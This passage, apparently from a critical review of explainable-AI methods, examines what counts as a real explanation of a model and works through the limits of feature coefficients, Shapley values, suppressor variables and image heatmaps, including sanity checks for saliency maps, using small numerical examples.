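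An expert may also reject a true explanation of a good model. Afroogh and colleagues describe models that use a feature unrelated to the outcome to correct other features. In their example, age does not predict whether a borrower will default, but it affects other measurements that do. The model uses age to subtract that effect and becomes more accurate. A credit officer who saw age among the important features would probably object, even though the explanation is correct. When an explanation conflicts with domain knowledge, the error may be in the model, the explanation or the expert's knowledge, and the conflict alone does not show which.

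Another difficulty is that some domains have hardly any theory. Kovalerchuk and colleagues raise this themselves, with the example of predicting film ratings, and leave it open. A rule that people who liked two heist films usually like a third is readable and may be accurate, but no science of taste supports it, and it could remain merely explainable forever. Páez would not worry much about films, since users of a recommendation service are generally happy with good suggestions and lose little from a bad one.

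Afroogh and colleagues' example from medicine is harder to dismiss. Doctors have prescribed acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades because trials showed that it works, even though its mechanism is still not fully understood. One could count the trials as domain knowledge beyond the dataset, but then the survey's second ground for accepting a model just adds to the first, which is evidence that the model works. Sullivan observes in *SIDEs* that researchers often turn to machine learning because they have no theory to build on. The survey's highest grade is therefore hardest to reach in some of the fields where the models are most useful. The survey also leaves open what happens when experts in a field disagree. The same model could then count as explained for one cardiologist but not for her colleague.

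Whether a term is foreign depends on the audience. Most radiologists don't understand an explanation that traces gradients back through a network, but the engineer who maintains the software does. Kovalerchuk and colleagues concede that such an account can be a deep explanation for a computer scientist, and that a physician needs a different explanation from the person who plans the hospital's staffing. An explanation is therefore a quasi-explanation only for a particular audience. Once the audience is named, the definition works quite well, and it covers a common failing, one that Páez notes: many researchers build explanations for themselves instead of for the doctors and parole officers who will have to use them, and who have no reason to become computer scientists.

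Vocabularies also change, and the survey's wording allows for this by excluding terms that have no meaning in the domain "yet". In 1953 the anaesthetist Virginia Apgar proposed rating newborn babies by adding up scores from 0 to 2 for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. This looks like a sum of unlike things, which the survey treats as meaningless, partly because changing the units can reverse which feature seems to matter more. Fixed scores avoid the problem with units, and after decades of use "an Apgar of 9" is as familiar in delivery rooms as a pulse rate. Some terms that are foreign to medicine today may also become familiar, but only if clinicians find that they predict something worth knowing.

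### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Newton explained why the planets move as they do, not how Kepler's formulas turn one number into another, which was never obscure. Post hoc methods try to explain the model's calculations instead. Rudin stresses that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not to how the world works, and Afroogh and colleagues set out what happens when people confuse the two. An explanation succeeds if it correctly identifies a cause inside the model. It fails if it treats a mere correlation inside the model as a cause, if it is right about the model but wrongly suggests that the same cause operates in the world, or if it presents a correlation that the model has picked up as if it explained the world.

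If changing a patient's chromatin score from 8 to 3 changes a model's output from "malignant" to "benign", then the score is a cause of the output. The score is useful to the model because it is a sign of the disease, but this does not show that abnormal chromatin causes cancer, or that a drug that smoothed the chromatin would cure it.

An explanation of a model can still teach us about the world under some conditions. Sullivan (2019), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity or opacity. If she is right, doctors could learn about a disease from an opaque network once independent studies had confirmed the signs it relies on, but could learn nothing from a readable rule that rests on a coincidence in the data. Sullivan compares machine-learning models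 without such evidence to scientific toy models, which show how something could come about. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, re-examines the comparison and treats such machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving its mechanism, as Kepler's laws did before Newton.

A doctor who has read the rule about x1, x2 and x3 already knows everything about how the model works, because the rule is the whole model. To find out why those three limits are associated with the disease, someone has to study patients or tissue, not just the model.

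## Feature weights and Shapley values

Many explanations of a prediction consist of one number per feature, and the oldest source of such numbers is the linear model. It multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, also called a weight, and adds up the results. Kovalerchuk and colleagues think the common textbook description of linear models as readable is generally wrong. They make an exception when all the features measure the same thing, such as a share price on successive days. But medical data usually mix blood pressure, cholesterol and temperature, and doctors have no use for the sum of a blood pressure and a temperature. Kovalerchuk and colleagues have doubts even about adding systolic to diastolic pressure, because the first describes the arteries while the heart is pumping and the second while it rests.

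### Coefficients and their units

Suppose a model scores objects as

3 × length + 1 × weight,

with length in metres and weight in kilograms. Length has the larger coefficient, so it looks three times as important. If someone measures length in decimetres instead, its coefficient falls to 0.3 and weight looks more important. An object that is 2 m long and weighs 4 kg scores 10 both times. Nothing about the model or the objects has changed, so the ranking of the coefficients can't be a fact about either. Kovalerchuk and colleagues make this point with a similar example, and complain that several automated machine-learning products offer the coefficients to users as an interpretation.

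The usual response is to multiply the coefficient by the difference between this object's value and the average. If the mean length is 1.5 m, length contributes 3 × (2 − 1.5) = 1.5. In decimetres it contributes 0.3 × (20 − 15), which is also 1.5. If the mean weight is 5 kg, weight contributes 1 × (4 − 5) = −1. The two contributions add up to 0.5, the difference between this object's score and the average object's score of 9.5. When the features are independent, coefficient × (value − mean) is the Shapley value of a feature in a linear model, and it does not depend on the units.

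The Shapley value measures something different from the coefficient. An object of average length gets a Shapley value of 0 for length, however steeply the score rises with length. To compare features over all objects, one can multiply each coefficient by the feature's spread. This also removes the units, but it makes importance depend on the population.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues prefer to have a domain expert choose the smallest difference that matters on each feature, which then serves as one step. In their example, 10 m of length offsets 50 kg of weight along the boundary between two classes. If the expert chooses steps of 2 m and 5 kg, 5 steps of length offset 10 steps of weight, so the model is more sensitive to length. If the weight step is 25 kg instead, 5 steps of length offset only 2 of weight, so the model is more sensitive to weight. The ranking still depends on the choice of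 steps, but the expert can defend that choice with reasons from the domain.

The objection about units applies to raw coefficients but not to Shapley values. The objection that the sum means nothing in the domain is harder to settle. Coefficients have units, so if the score were a price in euros, the 3 would be in euros per metre and the 1 in euros per kilogram, and the model would be adding euros to euros. The sum is therefore as meaningful as the output. A doctor can meaningfully add percentage points of risk, but not points on an arbitrary scale. Even when the units match, the features may not act separately in reality. Using a linear model without interaction terms means assuming, for example, that high blood pressure adds as much risk at 40 as it does at 80, and only medical evidence can support that assumption.

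### Dividing a prediction among the features

In most other models the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so there is no single coefficient to start from. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved an abstract version of this problem in 1953, when he asked how the players in a cooperative game should divide what they have won together. In machine learning, the features take the place of the players and the prediction takes the place of the winnings. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

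φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the amount that i adds to S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. In other words, one reveals the features one at a time in a random order, notes how much the output changes when i's turn comes, and averages over all the orders.

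*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains that this rule is the only one that meets four conditions: a feature that adds nothing gets a share of zero, relabeling the features does not change their shares, the shares add up to the total, and each feature's share in a sum of two games is the sum of its shares in the two games.

A model with two conditions illustrates the formula. It returns 1 ("malignant") if clump thickness is above 8.5 and bland chromatin is above 7.5, and 0 otherwise. The Wisconsin patient, with scores of 9 and 8, gets a 1. A comparison patient who meets neither condition supplies any score that is not yet known. The output is therefore 0 when at most one of the Wisconsin patient's scores is known, and 1 when both are. Clump thickness adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, ½.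 Bland chromatin also gets ½, and the two values add up to 1.

With an "or" in place of the "and", the model returns 1 if either condition holds. Whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½ again. The feature scores are the same for both models, but a doctor might well ask whether a lower chromatin score would have changed the answer, and it would have only under "and".

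### Filling in the features left out

A model needs all of its inputs, so anyone computing Shapley values has to decide what v(S) means when some are unknown. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three common choices. The first is to copy the missing values from a single reference case, as in the example above. The second, the marginal choice, is to draw them from many reference cases and average the outputs. The third, the conditional choice, is to average only over cases that resemble the patient on the known features. They consider the choice among these options to be often the most consequential decision in a Shapley explanation.

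Averaging alone changes the scores. Suppose 20% of patients meet the thickness condition and 50% meet the chromatin condition, independently of each other. The "and" model's average output is 0.1 when nothing is known, 0.5 when only the thickness condition is known to be met, 0.2 when only the chromatin condition is, and 1 when both are. Thickness then gets ½ × (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.6 and chromatin gets ½ × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.3. The rarer finding's score is twice as high, although the two conditions play the same role in the model.

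The marginal and conditional choices can give different values when features are related. Suppose a model looks only at clump thickness, half of all patients meet the thickness condition, and the same half meets the chromatin condition. The marginal choice gives thickness 0.5 and chromatin 0. The conditional choice gives each feature 0.25 because a high chromatin score implies thick clumps, so half of the credit goes to a feature the model ignores.

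The marginal choice avoids that result, but it runs the model on patients who never occur, with thick clumps and normal chromatin. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) reviews both weaknesses and a proposal to fill in values according to the causal relations among the features, which requires knowing those relations. It finds none of these options more broadly applicable than the others.

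Even the range of the reference cases can reverse the sign of a Shapley value. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the average of x₂² is 13, and the Shapley value of x₂ is −16 + 13 = −3. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. The model is the same in both cases, and raising x₂ from 4 lowers its output, so a person who took the +12 as advice to raise x₂ would end up with a worse score.

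### TreeExplainer and the second black box

The number of sets S doubles with each added feature. Nine features have 512 subsets and thirty have more than a billion, so SHAP, the tool that made Shapley values popular in machine learning, usually estimates the values from samples. TreeExplainer, part of the SHAP family, uses the structure of decision trees to calculate the values much faster, in polynomial time. It works for single trees, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

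In their survey, Kovalerchuk and colleagues discuss an illustration in which a model predicts a mortality rate of 4, and TreeExplainer breaks it down as 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2 for four named features. TreeExplainer's developers call this a "white box" explanation. Kovalerchuk and colleagues object that the user began with one unexplained number and now has four more, without knowing why she should accept them, what they mean in medicine, or why it makes sense to add them. Unless she learns more, they argue, one black box is being used to explain another.

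These questions can be answered, but not in medical terms. Anyone who has the model and the reference cases can recompute the four numbers, so the procedure is not a black box in the ordinary sense. The 3 means that learning this feature's value raised the predicted rate by 3, averaged over all orders in which the features could be revealed. Adding the numbers makes sense because Shapley required the shares to add up. They would add up even in a model whose features interact strongly, so the fact that they do is no evidence about how the disease works.

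But the survey is right about a user who sees only the four numbers. Afroogh and colleagues likewise treat a set of importance values as a second model that stands in for the first. The "and" and "or" models show how much such a stand-in can leave out. In Sheh and Monteath's terms, the scores identify the features but not how the model used them.

### What the scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of ambiguity is general among methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the reference cases, which they call the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score its own function would give it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

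The theorem concerns a user who has only the scores and wants to know how the model behaves near a particular case, for instance whether raising a feature raises the output. Any rule for reading the scores does no better than guessing, in that its worst-case rate of correct alarms never exceeds its worst-case rate of false ones. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the case while varying freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not.

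A single feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose the case has the value 0 on that feature and the baseline consists of two cases, at −1 and 1. Completeness fixes the score at f(0) − ½[f(−1) + f(1)]. If f(0) = 0 and the model is rising there, the score is 1 when the model returns −1 at both baseline points, and −1 when it returns 1 at both. A model that is falling at 0 can also have either score. So the score depends on the model's behavior far from the case, although the user asked about its behavior nearby.

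The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly detects whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. The theorem is also about the worst case, and a network trained on real data may be nothing like the models in the proof.

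They therefore looked at average performance too. For simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the score has the wrong sign for the local slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range, recorded the network's response, and checked whether the scores would have predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which all examine the model near the case, did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The task favours local methods because it tests the effects of small changes to a single case. A test of why a case differs from the average might have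 favoured SHAP.

Even so, people use Shapley values to answer local questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that used them to judge which patient eligibility criteria could be dropped. The researchers inferred from values close to zero that a criterion "had no effect" on the hazard ratio, the trial's measure of survival, but the theorem shows that this inference is unsafe.

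Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly instead. If the output cannot change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a 5% change in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, can move the output by more than 1%. The test gives no false alarms and has a detection rate above 90%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this is not a general substitute.

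Another option is to score features in groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed. In the "and" model, a score of 1 for thickness and chromatin together, and 0 for either alone, would let the doctor see that the model needs both features, which is not clear from a score of one half for each.

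### When an important feature scores zero

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argued on logical grounds that even exact Shapley values can give features the wrong importance, so better estimation would not help. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation (a minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction) and irrelevant otherwise. The first evidence came from exhaustively enumerating functions, which is feasible only for a few features, as *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports that the problems are fairly common among classifiers with yes-or-no features.

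A model in Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, has only two features and four possible inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row. When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. The Shapley values are calculated by treating the four rows as equally likely. The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x₁ is known, 1.25 when only x₂ is known, and 1 when both are known. Learning x₁ raises the average by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Learning x₂ raises the average by 0.5 if it comes first and leaves it unchanged if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25, and the irrelevant feature gets all the credit.

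In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe continuous models with equally misleading scores, including a family of models whose output never changes faster than a fixed rate. They want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP.

How much this damages SHAP depends on what one takes the scores to mean. Létoffé and colleagues call a set of scores misleading unless a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant in their logical sense. Shapley values with averaged inputs were not designed to meet that condition. They describe how a case departs from the average, and in the table x₂ = 1 goes with higher outputs on average. x₁ scores zero because two opposite effects cancel. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue more generally in *Null importance* that "importance" covers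 several different questions, and that a zero means something different under each.

The example refutes the common belief that a Shapley value of zero means no influence, though Shapley's arithmetic is still correct. The logical standard also has a weakness. It requires the prediction to hold for every possible input, including combinations of scores that no patient has, so a feature can count as relevant because of cases that never arise.

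Defenders of SHAP mostly appeal to its usefulness. Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence based on discoveries made with its help and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations by May 2025, and they reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. A newsletter post, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, calls the critics' attitude "explainability perfectionism". It grants many of the criticisms, including that nobody knows what a perfect attribution method would look like, but treats them mainly as guidance for future research. This is a fair answer to demands for perfection, but a weaker one to the specific warning about zeros, which users can heed without giving up SHAP. Other researchers suggest that domain experts check SHAP's results, but Létoffé and colleagues consider such checks error-prone for complex models.

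Marques-Silva and colleagues have also proposed a fix that keeps Shapley's formula but changes the quantity it divides among the features. In their version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the table above, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. An irrelevant feature never receives credit. Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates these corrected scores from random orderings of the features. Checking a guarantee over every possible input would take too long for complex models, so nuSHAP checks it against a sample, such as the training data, and the guarantee covers only that sample.

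In the 2026 paper, Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers with four features, about 0.4 on one of spam e-mails with 57, and 0 on images of handwritten digits. These figures are more mixed than the paper's summary of "essentially no correlation", though the two tools rank features very differently on most of the larger datasets. Because the tools measure different things, the disagreement alone doesn't show which ranking a user should prefer. The corrected scores also don't recover everything that the original ones lose. For a patient who meets both conditions, they still assign ½ to each feature in both the "and" model and the "or" model.

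### Suppressor variables

A score can also describe a good model correctly and still mislead people about the data. Suppose someone wants to know how much jam is in a jar without opening it. One feature, x₁, is the weight of the full jar, and the other, x₂, is the weight of an identical empty one. If s is the weight of the jam and d is the weight of the glass, then

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, so x₁ − x₂ = s.

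The best model subtracts x₂ from x₁, so their coefficients are −1 and 1. If heavy jars hold no more jam than light ones, x₂ is unrelated to the target, yet its coefficient is as large as x₁'s. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) presents the same equations for a signal and a source of noise.

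Kovalerchuk and colleagues say in their 2020 survey that coefficients can express importance meaningfully when the features are of the same kind, such as two lengths in metres. Here both features are weights in grams, but the coefficients still make the glass seem as informative as the full jar, which casts doubt on that claim.

Shapley values do not solve the problem. If a jar holds 3 g more jam than average and its glass is 2 g heavier than average, the full jar weighs 5 g more than average. Under the marginal choice, the formula for linear models gives 5 to the full weight and −2 to the empty weight. For the conditional choice, suppose the weights of jam and glass are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The expected amount of extra jam is then 2.5 g given only the full weight, 0 g given only the empty weight, and 3 g given both. The full weight therefore scores 2.75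 and the empty weight, which is the suppressor, scores 0.25, so the suppressor still gets a share, though a smaller one.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), researchers built a benchmark from linear data in which they knew which features were related to the target, and many popular explanation methods performed poorly when suppressors were present. The result depends on their definition of importance as a statistical dependence between a feature and the target. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish several other definitions, and the empty jar comes out differently under them:

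| A feature is irrelevant if ... | Weight of the empty jar |
|---|---|
| it is statistically unrelated to the target | Irrelevant |
| it adds no information once the other features are known | Relevant |
| leaving it out does not worsen the best possible prediction | Relevant |
| the model's output never depends on it | Relevant |
| changing it in the world would not change the target | Irrelevant |

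Someone who wants to know what the model computes should expect a non-zero score, and a zero would be unfaithful. A biologist looking for signs of a disease usually cares about the first or the last row, and for her a non-zero score is a false positive. The scores do not show which features are suppressors, so she would have to test each feature's relation to the disease separately. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that counterfactual explanations have the same problem. They may recommend changing a suppressor, which would change the model's output without helping the patient.

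The confusion can be serious when the feature is a protected attribute such as sex or race. For example, an aptitude test might give one group 5 points too few, although the two groups are equally able. A model that adds the points back has to use group membership, so group membership gets a non-zero score. But the model's predictions are unrelated to group membership, so they satisfy the fairness criterion known as demographic parity. An auditor who took the non-zero score as proof of discrimination and had the feature removed would restore the 5-point penalty.

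## Heatmaps over images, text and time series

A 224 by 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, too many for anyone to read a list of their scores. Explanations of image classifiers are therefore usually heatmaps the size of the input. Heatmaps from different methods look much alike, but their scores can mean quite different things.

### How to compute a heatmap

A network with three inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the brightness of three pixels, and let the network have two hidden units and one output:

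h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ + x₃), f = h₁ + h₂.

The step max(0, ·), known as a ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. If the pixels are 1, 1 and 4, then h₁ = 1, h₂ = 5 and the output f is 6.

The simplest heatmap scores each pixel by its gradient. The output rises twice as fast as x₁, so pixel 1 scores 2. Pixel 2 scores 0, because it lowers h₁ as fast as it raises h₂, and pixel 3 scores 1. In a real network, one backward pass computes all the gradients. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, point out that gradients explain a change in the output rather than the output itself. For a car detector, they show what would make the image look more or less like a car. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value comes closer to showing what makes it look like one now. The scores are then 2, 0 and 4, which add up to the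 output, as they always do in ReLU networks without constant terms.

Covering replaces part of the input with a neutral value and records how far the output falls, so it needs no gradients. With 0 as the neutral value, covering pixel 1 lowers the output from 6 to 5, covering pixel 2 leaves it at 6, and covering pixel 3 lowers it to 2. Pixel 3 is now the most important, whereas the gradient was largest for pixel 1. The two methods disagree because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while covering measures the effect of a large one. Pixel 3 starts well above 0, so covering it changes the input a lot. Lowering pixel 1 soon brings h₁ down to zero, and h₁ then stays there. On photographs, researchers cover a patch at a time, which takes one run of the network per patch. The result depends on the neutral value, much as Shapley values depend on the reference cases. Covering single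 patches also misses duplicated evidence, because if either of two patches is enough for the prediction, covering one of them changes nothing.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the units below, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give the redistribution rule. Leaving aside a small stabilising term, it is

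Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ ] Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the upper layer, aᵢ is the activity of unit i in the lower layer, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. Each lower unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Montavon and colleagues compare this to current flowing through a circuit.

In the toy network, the output of 6 passes 1 to h₁ and 5 to h₂. The 1 came from 2 − 1, so pixel 1 receives 2 and pixel 2 receives −1. The 5 came from 1 + 4, so pixel 2 receives 1 and pixel 3 receives 4. The totals are 2, 0 and 4, which match gradient × input, as they do in any ReLU network without constant terms. When contributions nearly cancel, however, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become very large. The stabilising term limits this. Another solution is to pass relevance only along positive contributions,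 in which case pixel 1 receives all of h₁'s relevance and the totals become 1, 1 and 4.

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Covering with 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| LRP, basic rule | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, works on a coarser scale. A convolutional network computes feature maps, grids that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the maps Aᵏ from the last convolutional layer and averages the gradient of the class score y over the Z cells of each one:

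αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

It then adds up the maps, using these averages as weights, and sets negative results to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

In VGG, a standard image network, L has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide. The map can show where the cat is, but not that its stripes mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues found that these maps closely resemble maps made by covering patches of the image, and take far less computation. To recover the detail, they multiplied the maps by the output of Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

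### Why the survey calls heatmaps quasi-explanations

The survey includes a photograph of a boat that Montavon and colleagues used to illustrate what an explanation looks like. The marked pixels mean something only to a viewer who can supply the concept "mast". Kovalerchuk and colleagues distinguish between how a method found the pixels and why those pixels are the right ones. Tracing gradients backwards explains only how the method found them, so they criticize heatmaps, like TreeExplainer, for using one black box to explain another.

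The viewer may also read the wrong concept into a heatmap. If the heatmap highlights a mast, the network may have learned something like "mast", or it may respond to any thin vertical line against the sky. Either network would mark the same pixels, so telling them apart would require another image, such as a photograph of a flagpole.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues take their second example from Samek and colleagues, who show three heatmaps for a handwritten 3. One is random, and another marks the whole digit, which separates it from the background but not from an 8 or a 9. The third marks the horizontal bar in the middle and the gap on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke. Kovalerchuk and colleagues add that these pixels would be less informative if the alternative were a 2. A heatmap therefore explains why the digit is a 3 rather than something else, usually without specifying the alternative.

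Samek and colleagues prefer the third map partly because it matches human intuition, which makes it plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful. The survey goes further and considers a method a failure if the features it marks cannot be matched with human expertise. Like the survey's definition of "explained", that standard rules out true accounts of faulty models, such as a faithful map of a network that recognised a 3 by the thickness of the pen.

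The survey's other complaint draws on experiments in which networks learned to fit images with random labels. Such a network has learned nothing about the objects, yet anyone can compute a heatmap for it, and Kovalerchuk and colleagues consider it an open question how to tell these heatmaps from meaningful ones. So the existence of a heatmap is no evidence that a network has learned anything sensible. The method is at fault if the heatmap looks the same as a properly trained network's, but producing a heatmap isn't necessarily a fault, because a network that has memorised its training images still responds to some pixels more than others.

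### The randomisation checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ("saliency map" is another name for a heatmap), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. In their first check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and recomputed the heatmap after each stage. For Inception v3, a network trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, this took 17 stages. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a heatmap that depended on that learning should have changed a great deal.

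For the second check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
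| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, becoming more disconnected |
| Guided Backprop | Shows no change | Changes somewhat, but still marks most of the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Shows no change | No separate finding in the main text |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Keeps the object's shape but loses the signs | Keeps the object's shape but changes the signs |

The result in the last row depends on whether the map shows the signs of the scores. Many programs display only the size of each score, and displayed that way, the bird in one test photograph remained recognisable after several stages of randomisation. When positive and negative scores were kept apart, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the evidence lists both methods as passing without qualification, which is right only if the signs are kept. The shape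 survives because these methods multiply by the input or something close to it. If the image is a white digit on black, the background is zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps. For a network with one convolutional layer, they showed that edges stand out even with random weights, because a pixel's gradient depends on which of the units around it are active, and that pattern changes at an edge but stays the same across a uniform area. A person who sees the outline of a bird in such a heatmap will naturally conclude that the network was responding to the bird.

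### What a failed check shows

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the problem was more widespread. Several LRP variants and most other methods that alter the backward pass failed, and only DeepLIFT passed. They proved why the positive-only rule fails. It multiplies the relevance scores at each backward step by a matrix without negative entries. Under conditions that fully connected layers satisfy, a long chain of such matrices approaches one that turns every starting point into the same pattern, differing only in scale. The choice of class determines the starting point, so it has little effect on the final map. On one photograph, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. The proof does not apply to the basic LRP rule because that rule is equivalent to gradient × input.

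In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected to the checks themselves, blaming the test images. An ImageNet photograph typically has a single object in the middle, so a trained network and a random one might both reasonably respond to it. They made pictures that each contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. The gradient and Guided Backprop both marked only the relevant object when the network was trained, and both objects when it was random. Guided Backprop can therefore depend on what a network has learned. They concluded that the check, when done carefully, may be too weak to choose between methods.

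Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the check to rank methods. Several of them helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the ranking, but their arguments can be judged separately. One is that the check gives better scores to heatmaps that differ more from the previous network's, so pure noise, drawn afresh for each network, scores almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, which inflates their scores.

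They also argue that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can make the lake relevant. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should hardly have changed. In deletion tests, which remove the regions a map ranks highest and measure the drop in output, Guided Backprop and several LRP variants beat the plain gradient. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should react to the model's parameters, but would use the randomisation check only to establish whether it reacts at all.

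This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change. It does not account for the cat and spaniel result, because Sixt and colleagues left that network intact and changed only the class to be explained. In addition, Binder and colleagues defend other LRP variants, which keep some negative relevance.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, trace the clear pictures and the failed checks to the same cause. A ReLU passes on signals only from units whose weights point roughly the same way as the input. Guided Backprop and positive-only LRP also remove negative terms during the backward pass, and the sum of the remaining terms points towards the input. They proved that the heatmap is approximately a copy of the image in a random network with one large hidden layer. They conclude that these maps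 represent the input information the network uses for its decision, rather than scores for the pixels. That may be true of a trained network, but an untrained one has no learned decision to explain, and its map can look just as convincing.

Researchers still run the check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a "complementary diagnostic tool" while acknowledging the criticisms, and *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applies it to 200 chest X-rays. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), a steering model's heatmap still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the original after the model's weights were completely randomised. The paper reasonably concludes that the heatmap depends substantially on the trained weights, but the remaining correlation also means that the road scene and the network's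 architecture account for a good part of it.

### Finding irrelevant cues

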